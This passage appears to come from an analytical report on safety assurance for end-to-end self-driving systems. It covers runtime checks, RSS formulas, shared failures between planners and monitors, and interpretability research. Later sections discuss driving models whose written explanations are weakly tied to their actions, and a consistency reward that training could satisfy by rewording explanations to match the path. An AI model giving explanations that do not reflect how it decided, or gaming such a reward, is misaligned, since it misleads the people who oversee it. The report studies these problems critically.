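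Waymo's safety record may also become a weaker guide as the company changes its software. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, responded to rumours that Waymo was switching to end-to-end AI. He said that such a robotaxi would be "a completely different vehicle" and that any claim that Waymo's existing safety data applied to it would be suspect.

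### General Motors' "compound AI"

GM plans to use one architecture for everything from basic driver assistance to driverless personal cars. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), written for GM by its director of onboard autonomy, describes the design. Shared encoders first combine the sensor data into vectors. Networks called perception decoders then turn these vectors into a readable map and "tracks", which follow each road user over time. The path generator receives the map, the tracks and the encoders' vectors. Finally, "guardrails" test the path against physics, the drivable area and safety margins.

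An assessor could test the tracks and map by comparing them with labelled recordings, and the guardrails by feeding in an invented map, a set of tracks and a bad path. Agarwal contrasts this design with a pure end-to-end network that has guardrails added around it. The guardrails make such a network safer, but engineers still can't see why it chose a path, and it still needs a great deal of data. GM's readable tracks should help engineers understand the system's choices, for example by showing whether a car that failed to brake had detected the pedestrian.

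They don't show how the path generator used that information, since it also receives the vectors. Koopman told Yoshida that people need some data structure in the middle of an end-to-end system that lets them "wiretap" it, and that companies had not explained how they would provide one. Bosch has a similar design, whose interfaces adapt during joint training. At the same event, an audience member asked Mathias Pillin, the chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, how interpretable those interfaces are. Yoshida reports that Pillin either had no good answer or misunderstood the question.

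GM's account contains no measurements and mentions almost no drawbacks, so readers have to infer them. Perception decoders need training data that shows where road users and lanes really are, whereas a pure end-to-end network can learn from driving alone. Engineers also have to write and maintain the guardrails, which will sometimes reject a good path.

The shared encoders add another risk. Agarwal writes that the guardrails can use the decoded tracks and map, which come from the same encoders as the path. If the encoders miss a pedestrian in low sun, the path may run through her position and the guardrails may have no track to compare it with. GM also intends to derive every product from a single general system. An improvement would then reach all of its cars, but an error could also reach them all, including those whose drivers are no longer watching the road.

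### Mobileye's sensing state and its written safety rule

Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, also calls its design compound AI but relies more on fixed calculations. Its networks produce a "sensing state", a readable model of road users, lanes and obstacles, and other software plans from it. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) acknowledges that a sensing state may be too poor to represent everything that matters, as with the feet under the van, and calls this bias. But using one greatly reduces the training data the system needs. For example, tractors rarely stand directly in the car's lane but are more common beside the road. A network that has to list every vehicle can learn what tractors look like from the roadside scenes, while a network that learns only from steering and braking needs scenes with a tractor in the lane.

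Mobileye aims for 10 million hours of driving between critical failures. To show why data alone may not be enough, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a network with 1,000 rare flaws, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. Together the flaws cause one failure per million hours, so the developer must fix 900 of them to reach the target. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would reveal one flaw a day, and they conclude that the repairs would take around three years. The expected time is longer, about 6.3 years, because each repair makes the next failure rarer, and this assumes that no repair introduces a new flaw. Nobody knows how many such flaws a real network has, and the example comes from a competitor of the companies that rely on data.

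For safety, Mobileye uses written mathematics that it doesn't train. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called this model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into formulas:

- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- right of way is given, not taken;
- be careful where visibility is limited;
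- avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a minimum distance behind the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind, $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front and $\rho$ is the response time of the car behind. The formula covers a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as $b_{\text{lead}}$ while the car behind accelerates at $a$ during the response time. The car behind then brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder.

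Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², the car behind brakes at 4 m/s² and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time the car behind covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.4 metres because it accelerates. It is then travelling at 21.5 m/s and needs 57.8 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore

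$$10+0.4+57.8-25\approx 43\text{ metres,}$$

or a little over two seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The car behind brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
| The lead car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m |
| The response time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 63 m |
| The lead car is standing still | 68 m |

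If the gap falls below the minimum, the car behind must brake at 4 m/s² or harder, starting within the response time and continuing until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided it does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. The software calculates a limit for each road user separately and applies the strictest one, which keeps the calculation simple enough to verify.

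An outsider can check this logic with a pocket calculator. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, checked it more thoroughly in a project supported by Intel, which was also using RSS. Their own derivation confirmed the formula for common situations, but their modelling then showed that it can fail when the car behind has the better brakes. Suppose that in the example the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at no more than 3. The formula then allows a distance of zero, because the car behind would stop first. But it would hit the lead car while both were still braking unless it started about 1.7 metres back. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases, a kind of repair nobody could make to an error in the safe distance a trained network has learned.

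RSS also sets out who is responsible for a crash, but following it does not prevent every crash. If cars had to assume that someone might run out from behind every parked van, they could hardly move. The 2017 paper therefore allows a car to assume that hidden road users stay within certain speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. A car could obey RSS and still hit a pedestrian who stepped out faster than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should help set the values in the model, because those values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

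### When the lead car is missing from the list

The formula protects a car only from road users that its sensors have detected. If perception misses a car stopped in the lane ahead, RSS has no speed or position to put into the formula. It therefore calculates no minimum distance and sets no limit on the planner, which may hold 20 m/s while every check passes.

If perception doesn't report the stationary car until it is 30 metres away, the formula correctly gives a required gap of 68 metres, but too late. After half a second at constant speed, 20 metres remain. Even braking at 8 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. An incorrect speed is also dangerous. If the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s but perception reports 20, the software accepts a gap of 43 metres when 62 are needed.

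The proof remains valid in both cases because it assumes that the measurements are correct. *Certified Control* (2021) criticizes RSS in general for relying on the car's full perception system, which it considers too complex to verify. A regulator who approved a car because its braking rule has a mathematical proof would not have checked the car's perception, which is the harder part of the problem.

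Mobileye senses the road with two separate systems. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The company combines the two systems in the finished product, so both would have to miss the standing car for it to go undetected. The 2017 paper proposes a similar scheme with three subsystems, in which the majority decides whether a situation is dangerous. A majority vote does not work for questions such as where the lane is. For these, Mobileye uses a primary system that predicts the lane, a "guardian" that judges whether the prediction is valid, and a fallback that supplies another prediction if it is not. If the three fail independently, each with probability $\varepsilon$, the combined error is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

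### When the planner and the check fail together

Independence accounts for nearly all of the benefit in such calculations. Imagine a planner that makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and a runtime check that misses one error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance per hour that a dangerous action gets through is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000},$$

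or one in 10 million hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the planner's errors have a cause that also defeats the check, such as a pedestrian missing from a list that both use. The check misses all of those errors, along with one in 1,000 of the rest:

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\left(0.1+0.9\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)\approx\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The car is now about a hundred times more dangerous than in the first calculation, although the planner is no worse and the check still catches nearly all other errors.

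| Share of planner errors that also defeat the check | One dangerous action gets through in about |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 million hours |
| 1 in 100 | 900,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 hours |

A better check barely helps in the last row. Even if it missed only one in a million of the remaining errors, a dangerous action would still get through about once in 100,000 hours. Giving the check its own sensor would help more.

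Shared failures of this size do occur in research systems. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined the collisions of four end-to-end planners and found that between 10.6% and 20.7% involved an object that the planner had not detected. A check that relied on the planner's object list could not have compared the planned path with those objects. The study also tested a learned monitor that uses the planner's internal vectors. These collisions were harder than others to predict without many false alarms, but the monitor did predict some of them, so the vectors must contain traces of objects missing from the list. Such a monitor can therefore catch some collisions that a check using the shared list would miss, though nobody could verify the monitor line by line.

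Many tests can't reveal this problem. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) added a rule-based check after a learned planner at a self-driving company owned by Toyota. The check rejected paths that the car could not physically follow, that broke traffic rules or that came too close to the predicted positions of other road users, and replaced each with the nearest acceptable path from a prepared set. In simulation, collisions fell from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, a reduction of 95%. But the simulation replayed the output of the company's own perception system, which also fed the planner and the check, so the reduction applies only to planning errors. If the perception system had missed a pedestrian, she was also missing from the simulation, and the car could drive through her position without the test recording a collision.

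Developers can reduce the overlap by using different sensors, but failures can still share a cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which BMW used for its approved Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams, gives a simplified example. Three sensors each observe 1,000 pedestrians. The first misses none, the second misses one and the third misses two. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, it will fail to brake about 11 times in a million. Demonstrating this by testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times the number of pedestrians in the sensor test. The document also warns against assuming independence too readily. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detection and long stopping distances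 tend to coincide.

The 2017 RSS paper allows for shared failures with a factor $c$, the ratio of how often two subsystems fail together to how often they would do so by chance. If each of three subsystems fails with probability $p$ per hour, the chance that the majority misses a danger or raises a false alarm is at most $6cp^2$. With $p$ at one in 100,000 and $c=1$, that is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the paper's target of one in a billion. The invented planner and check correspond to a $c$ of about 100, at which the bound would be 60 times the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that $c$ should be small, since metal objects confuse radar but not cameras, and fog makes cameras miss objects while it makes lidar report objects that aren't there. This argument about sensors is plausible, but it is not a measurement of $c$. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020)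 multiplies the two failure rates, which assumes $c=1$, so two sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together once in 100 million. At $c=100$, they would fail together once in a million hours, which misses the paper's target of 10 million.

To be 95% confident from road testing that fewer than one in 1,000 of the invented planner's errors get past the check, a developer would need to examine about 3,000 errors and find none that did. At one error per 10,000 hours, this would take 30 million hours of driving. Showing directly that the complete car lets through less than one dangerous action in 10 million hours would take just as long. Dividing the system into parts therefore saves road testing only if the developer has another reason to believe that the parts fail separately.

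One such reason would be a design in which the check shares as little as possible with the planner. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists sensors, internal representations, clocks and control authority among what planners and monitors may share, and calls on researchers to state their assumptions about independence. Assessors could also create failures deliberately, for example by deleting a pedestrian from the planner's object list in simulation and seeing whether the check still stops the car. If it doesn't, the check and the planner depend on the same list. Such tests are quick, but they reveal only the kinds of overlap that someone thought to test. A warning that cameras can't see well, like the one in Tesla's cars that US regulators have investigated, is vulnerable to the same kind of shared failure if it relies on those cameras.

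*Synergistic Simplex* proves that a safety layer can use results from the learned system and keep its guarantee against missed obstacles, as long as those results come from a function that is independent of obstacle detection. In the paper's example, the safety layer uses the learned system's lane estimate. The car can't drive safely with a wrong lane estimate anyway, so using the estimate in the check adds no new way to fail. The guarantee would no longer hold if the check used the learned system's list of obstacles.

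### Do runtime checks make cars timid?

Critics object that runtime checks achieve safety through overcautious driving, which annoys passengers and blocks traffic. *Certified Control* describes a trade-off in which a conventional check can have only two of three properties: simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to catch every danger, and tolerant enough to avoid interfering with good driving. It cannot have all three because recognising danger without false alarms takes sophisticated perception, which is hard to verify. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, seldom intervenes needlessly but may brake too late.

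Experiments partly support the objection. In the tests by Vitelli and colleagues, the check made the car fall well behind a human driver's pace 29.5% more often, though it also cut uncomfortable braking by 92%. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested RSS as a limit on a faulty driving system. The car stayed stuck in every test in which an object remained in front of it. It also braked at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. An alternative that could switch between three complete driving channels kept the car moving more often and usually braked more gently.

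A similar trade-off arises when a car learns caution in training, not only when written rules impose it. *SAFER* (2026) retrained a planner that penalises predicted risk. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 km and those with vehicles from 20.6 to 16.0, but the share of drives in which the car became blocked rose from 6.6% to 11.0%.

RSS is most conservative when one set of values has to cover every road. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum distance between two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different braking conditions. It ranged from 1.4 metres, where the rear car has excellent brakes and the lead car very poor ones, to 727 metres, where the rear car is on ice and the lead car is on a good surface. Nobody would accept a 727-metre gap on a dry summer road. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts,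 such as "flat, dry, divided highway", each with its own limits. The proof still holds within each part, but the car may choose the wrong part, for example if it misjudges whether there may be ice on the next bridge. An assessor can test that choice separately, but the software that makes it is now safety-critical too.

Some checks have reduced collisions without slowing the car down. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added a layer that adjusts the paths of VAD, an end-to-end planner. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 while the car completed more of each route, so collisions per kilometre fell by almost a third. On a smaller set of 36 routes, the researchers removed the part that tests whether the car's outline would overlap an obstacle. The car drove almost exactly as far but collided 17 times instead of 10. When they instead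 removed the part that rewards progress, the car moved much less and had fewer collisions, even per kilometre, so driving more cautiously also made it safer.

Another idea is to vary the check's strictness. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) loosened a safety filter when the planner was confident and tightened it when it wasn't. In early tests on small race cars, this matched the lap times of the loosest fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions. On a public road, this approach could bring back the problem of shared failures, because a planner that has missed a pedestrian may be highly confident that the lane is empty. The filter would then loosen when the car most needs it to be strict.

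### Hazards that a rule does not cover

Runtime checks can also miss dangers that are hard to write as rules. RSS covers collisions between road users, so it does not address a flooded lane. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo's cars could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reported. Perception had worked in these cases, but neither the planner nor the validation layer stopped the car.

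Waymo's recall of July 2026 covered cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this either to failing to recognise the zone or to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is the missing-car problem again. The second is harder for a runtime check to correct, because the check would have to judge which of two dangers is worse rather than whether a path breaks a limit.

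Defenders of runtime checks reply that the planner is supposed to handle complex hazards and the check only has to stop the worst simple errors. Vitelli and colleagues designed their check on this basis, arguing that hard limits such as avoiding obstacles take far less engineering than a full set of rules for good driving. They leave the rest to a network that improves with data. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means the safety case for floods, fires and roadworks still depends on the opaque part of the system.

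Waymo uses learned models for more of the checking. Its vision-language model can interpret a police officer's hand signals or a burning vehicle, but Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space, so it uses them for advice. Its validation layer is also partly learned. That may allow it to catch dangers that nobody has written a rule for, but the learned part lacks the explicit formula that made RSS attractive to an assessor. When Koopman and colleagues found a gap in the RSS formula through modelling, they could derive the missing term from the physics and add it. An assessor who finds an equivalent error in a learned check can only run more scenarios to see how far the error extends, as with the planner.

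## Experiments that look inside end-to-end driving networks

Running more scenarios shows an assessor only what a network does, so some researchers search its internal values for signals that people can name, such as a red light or a left turn. If this worked well enough, an investigator could find out whether the network in a car that failed to brake had detected the pedestrian, even if the system kept no object list.

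In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University looked inside a small planner they built for the purpose. It receives images from one front camera, the car's motion over the last four seconds and a route instruction (left, right or straight). They trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's open dataset for end-to-end driving, which overrepresents rare situations such as roadworks.

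The planner gathers all of this in one list of 384 numbers. It starts the list from the car's motion and the route instruction, then updates it with information from the image in four rounds. It uses the final list to generate 50 candidate paths, each five seconds long. It then predicts how far each one will be from the path the human driver took, and picks the path with the lowest predicted error. Any information the planner uses to propose paths must therefore pass through those 384 numbers, which makes them a convenient place to look. The planner is small, but its average error was 1.40 metres, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three existing models.

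### How a sparse autoencoder works

Reading the 384 numbers one by one doesn't help much, because networks tend to mix several unrelated concepts in each. The same number might rise for red lights and for wet roads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites the list as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one thing. The Purdue version works in five steps:

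1. It standardises the list by subtracting typical values and scaling the result to a fixed length. Call the standardised list $x$.
2. It multiplies $x$ by a table of learned weights, $W$, which gives one score for each of 384 features.
3. It keeps the $k$ highest scores, here 24, and sets the rest to zero. This is the TopK step.
4. It sets any remaining negative scores to zero. This is the ReLU step.
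5. A second table of weights tries to rebuild $x$ from the few features that are left.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the formula

$$z=\text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(Wx,\,k))$$

where $z$ is the list of feature values. With four features and $k=2$, for example, scores of 0.9, −0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 would become 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0.

Training adjusts both tables of weights to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original. The autoencoder is trained without labels for its features, so researchers name them afterwards, usually by looking at the scenes in which each feature is strongest.

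### What the Purdue features respond to

Gagvani and colleagues found four clusters of features that tend to be active in the same scenes. Together, the clusters contain 161 of the 384 features. One is most active when the car is stopped or driving slowly straight ahead, another when it is driving fast and straight, and the other two in left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy.

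That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the route instruction is one of the planner's inputs, so the autoencoder found something the researchers had fed in. Most scenes also show straight driving. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight scenes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which fits the overall figure only if about 11% to 22% of scenes are turns. Always guessing "straight" would therefore be right at least 78% of the time. The split by speed has a similar explanation, since the planner also receives the car's recent motion.

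A more useful question is how much the features depend on the camera. The researchers took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three route instructions and with two motion histories, one stationary and one moving. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation in the features | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Recent motion alone | 24.0% |
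| Route and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with route, motion or both | 18.5% |

"Image alone" means the differences between images that remain after averaging over the six combinations of route and motion. A feature that rises at a red light only if the car is moving would count partly toward the combined share. The image plays some part in about a third of the variation, and the other two-thirds would be the same whatever the camera showed. Gagvani and colleagues take the combined share as evidence that the planner merges the image with its other inputs instead of just copying those inputs forward.

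The 14.3% is not the camera's share of control over the driving, because a red light could change very few features and still stop the car. The shares also depend on the experiment, which paired every image with every instruction, including instructions to turn left where the road has no left turn. Still, the result is a reason to check whether the planner relies too heavily on the car's own motion.

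To test whether particular objects affect the planned path, the researchers edited the images. A vision-language model suggested one change per scene, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and an image editor made it. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. The planner then ran again on the edited images with the same motion and route. In one case, a red light changed the planned path from driving forward to a full stop. In another, a clearly visible new stop sign shortened the path only slightly. The image editor made mistakes, and once deleted parked cars while adding a sign.

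The researchers also changed the features directly. Turning up feature 137 increased braking in all 64 test scenes, so changing a single feature can alter the planned path. If the features meant what they seem to mean, turning up those that rise when a light turns red should also make the car brake. The directions of the two effects matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between the effects was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other.

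The mismatch was worse for the curvature of the path. For about 60% of features, turning them up had the opposite effect from the one their natural activity suggested. A name based on the scenes in which a feature is active can therefore be quite wrong about what the feature does.

In a last experiment, a small added network used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 paths. This cut the error of the chosen path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. The same network cut the error by 2.74% when it received the original 384 numbers instead, and by 2.86% with an encoder trained only on this task. Most of the gain therefore came from adding a correction network, though the features helped a little.

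All of these tests were open-loop, so nobody knows how the altered planner would behave when its own steering affects what it sees next. A production network takes input from several cameras and may have no single list through which all the information passes. In that case, researchers would have to choose which parts of the network to examine, and could miss a path by which information affects the driving.

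### Switching features off

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) of the automotive supplier Aumovio used sparse autoencoders on two planners that other researchers had built, GTRS and iPad. GTRS is easier to study because it gives each candidate path separate scores for collisions, traffic lights, progress and so on. Motzkus and Bernhard replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how each score changed.

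In one experiment, a feature for "car ahead" affected the traffic-light score. A car close in front often means there is a junction or a light, so the planner had learned to treat the car as a sign of the light. This works most of the time, but it might fail at a red light where no other car is waiting, and an ordinary test drive in traffic would rarely reveal the problem.

In iPad, removing the rear camera changed none of the features, and the researchers found no measurable effect on the output. A buyer who sees a rear camera on the specification sheet would presumably assume the planner uses it.

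Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features in GTRS for good and ran it on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark:

| Score (0–1, higher is better) | Autoencoder added | Three features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

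Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the improvement over the original planner is about 0.07 rather than 0.10. The car also became more cautious, as the progress score shows. The researchers chose these three features because one of them worsened several scores and the other two were closely correlated with it. They had not worked out what the features represent, so the repair may be more useful to an engineer than to an investigator who needs an explanation.

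In their comparison of autoencoders, one version reproduced 98% of the variation in the planner's internal values, yet the overall score fell to 0.418. The missing 2% evidently contained something the planner needed. A larger version raised the score to 0.552 before anyone had switched anything off. Score changes of several hundredths can therefore come from the autoencoder itself.

### Building the concepts into the planner

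Developers can force a network to use concepts they have chosen, instead of searching for concepts in a finished network. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) did this at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their planner is a trained network but not an end-to-end system, because a separate perception module supplies it with a list of objects. It scores 146 candidate paths by how human-like each one is.

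CW-Net replaces the last layer of the planner with two new ones. The first learns from labelled scenes to estimate concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second scores the path using only those estimates. In simulation, the modified planner's driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure.

When the system signalled a concept, it was correct less than one time in four (average precision was 23%), though it caught about three-quarters of real cases (recall was 77%). Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors are useful because they show what the planner fails to distinguish.

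In one example on a private test track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a peak in "approaching stopped vehicle" just before each stop, although there was no vehicle. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* calls the explanations accurate, and in this case the display correctly described the planner but was wrong about the road.

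In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, but the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%. The driver became more careful and switched the system on at lower speeds. An analysis later found that perception had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit him, and a separate emergency brake had stopped the car each time. This is a good argument for both runtime checks and looking inside the planner, since the car seemed to behave correctly from the outside.

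The displays also helped people who weren't in the car. After seeing the concepts in recorded scenes, 8 of 9 Motional staff and 27 of 30 members of the public better understood why the car had acted as it did. In a further study with 100 people, those who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better in surprising situations and no worse in ordinary ones. The scenes for that study came from public roads in Las Vegas, but a person was driving while CW-Net ran in the background. CW-Net has therefore not been shown to help a driver supervise the planner in real traffic.

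Motional's Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist test is a counterexample, because the emergency brake acted without any concept. The claim is more defensible for the planner alone, whose final layer does receive only concepts. (One of the track tests, in which the car got stuck beside parked vehicles, used a different version that displayed concepts without using them to choose the path.)

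Even for the planner, a concept's name may not describe everything that its value carries. The final layer receives graded numbers rather than yes-or-no values, and small differences between them can carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage. De Santis, who works on similar models at MIT, told MIT News that such a model "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of". This probably happens in CW-Net, because with no more than ten concepts, most of them poorly detected, it still chose among 146 paths about as well as the original planner.

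### Cars that explain themselves in words

The reasons that Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 writes out look much easier to use, but the experiments so far don't justify assuming that they explain what the car does. If the text mentions a pedestrian and the car slows down, it may have slowed down for another reason.

*Alpamayo-R1* describes how Nvidia scores the agreement between what a model writes and how it plans to drive. A program converts the planned path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" and "go straight", and compares them with the intended action it extracts from the text. The score is 1 if they match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't parse the text. Using this score as a reward in training improved agreement by 37%.

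The score doesn't depend on the stated cause, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the speed bump" would both get 1 if the car slowed down. Training can also raise the score by changing the sentence to fit the path, which would make the explanation more convincing without giving it any more influence on the path.

Nvidia uses a separate reward to check the causes stated in the text. Another AI model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation, and training raised the average grade from 3.1 to 4.5. But the references explain what human drivers did in recorded scenes, and other AI models wrote most of them. A high grade means that the text gives a sensible reason for the manoeuvre, though it can't establish that the network acted for that reason.

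The text and the car's actions could easily agree without any causal link between them, because the action expert described in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* uses the images as well as the text. The same images could separately produce the sentence and the braking, so the two would agree even if the car would still brake with the sentence deleted.

The reasoning may still improve driving. In Nvidia's simulations, the version trained with explanations left the road in 11% of 75 difficult scenarios, compared with 17% for a version trained on paths alone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the system reached its decision. Pavone also worked on Alpamayo-R1. Learning to explain scenes could help a network interpret them better even if the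 explanations it writes while driving have no effect on what it does.

To test for a causal link, researchers have to change the sentence and keep everything else fixed. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. They might replace "stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" with a statement that the path is clear, then let the model plan again. Because any change of wording can disturb the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

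$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}},a_{\text{own}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path the model planned with its own sentence, and $D$ is the distance between two paths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reversing the meaning moves the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4. Then only 0.1 metres of the change is due to the meaning. If blacking out the cameras moves the path by 5 metres, the sentence has very little effect in comparison.

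Manalu and colleagues found only small effects relative to blacking out the cameras, across all the models. They also erased the object that the model had named as its reason from the images, and checked whether the text and the path both changed. Overall, they concluded that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) similarly found that hiding an irrelevant object changed the decisions of vision-language models about as often as hiding the relevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the relevant object was hidden.

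*CausalDriveBench* (2026) went further and gave models contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and hard acceleration. The models produced nearly identical paths as long as they received images of the road or data on the car's recent motion. The reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5's paths in any condition.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) reached the opposite result for the same model and found evidence that the text does affect its driving. When researchers told Alpamayo 1.5 that there was a car on an empty road in the CARLA simulator, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. On another route, the model kept getting stuck because it wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and inserting an instruction to accelerate got it moving in every trial.

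The simulator may explain part of the disagreement. CARLA's images look unlike the real roads in Alpamayo's training data, so the model may rely on text when it can't interpret the images well. Small effects also add up in closed-loop driving but not in open-loop tests. Neither point fully explains why *CausalDriveBench* found no influence even without images.

Training seems to matter too. *VLADriveBench* found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in version 1.5, and attributes the difference to version 1.5's reinforcement learning. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not received that training, although Nvidia's paper describes it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that *VLADriveBench* found the reasoning to be a by-product in another model, ORION. So results can differ between models with similar-sounding explanations and between versions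 of the same model. A manufacturer that wants credit for its car's explanations should have to test the version it sells.

Training can make the explanations more faithful, but the gains so far are modest. Gammelli and Pavone report that their method improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing way of aligning reasons with actions. The need for fast decisions makes faithfulness harder to achieve. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that writing out reasons is too slow for real-time driving, and that a faster model may keep the benefits of learning from explanations but lose the link between reason and action.

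### What a regulator could use today

In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) argue that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust. At present their clearest use is debugging. A manufacturer would want to know about faults such as the unused rear camera and the planner that never received information about cyclists, which could go unnoticed on the road for a long time. A regulator could ask manufacturers what they have found by such methods and what they changed as a result. It wouldn't have to trust the interpretation, because faults like these are simple to confirm. For example, an assessor can black out the rear camera's images and see whether the planned path changes.

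Internal evidence can also help a regulator test a specific suspicion, such as that a car judges traffic lights partly by the vehicle in front. The manufacturer could look for features that respond to a car ahead and measure their effect on how the planner treats lights. It could then erase the leading car from recorded images, leave the red light in place, and see whether the car still plans to stop. If the result is worrying, the regulator can stage the same situation on a test track. The track test should count the most, since it doesn't depend on anyone having named a feature correctly. If the search finds nothing, the suspicion may still be correct, because the relevant signal may be spread over many features or missing from the autoencoder.

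Crash investigators could use edited images in the same way, by removing the pedestrian from the recording of a collision and running the network on it again. If the planned path stayed the same, her presence had made no difference to it, whatever explanation the car gave. If the path changed, the network had responded to her, though perhaps too late or too weakly. This test requires the manufacturer to keep the camera data and the exact version of the network that was driving. An edited image can mislead, so investigators should try several edits, including some that remove irrelevant objects.

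Written explanations are useful mainly when they conflict with the driving. *Drive the Thoughts* studies a monitor that compares the two while the car is moving. If the text describes a stop but the path has the car accelerating, something is wrong, regardless of which one caused the other. But if the model has missed a pedestrian, the text may describe a clear road and the path may match it.

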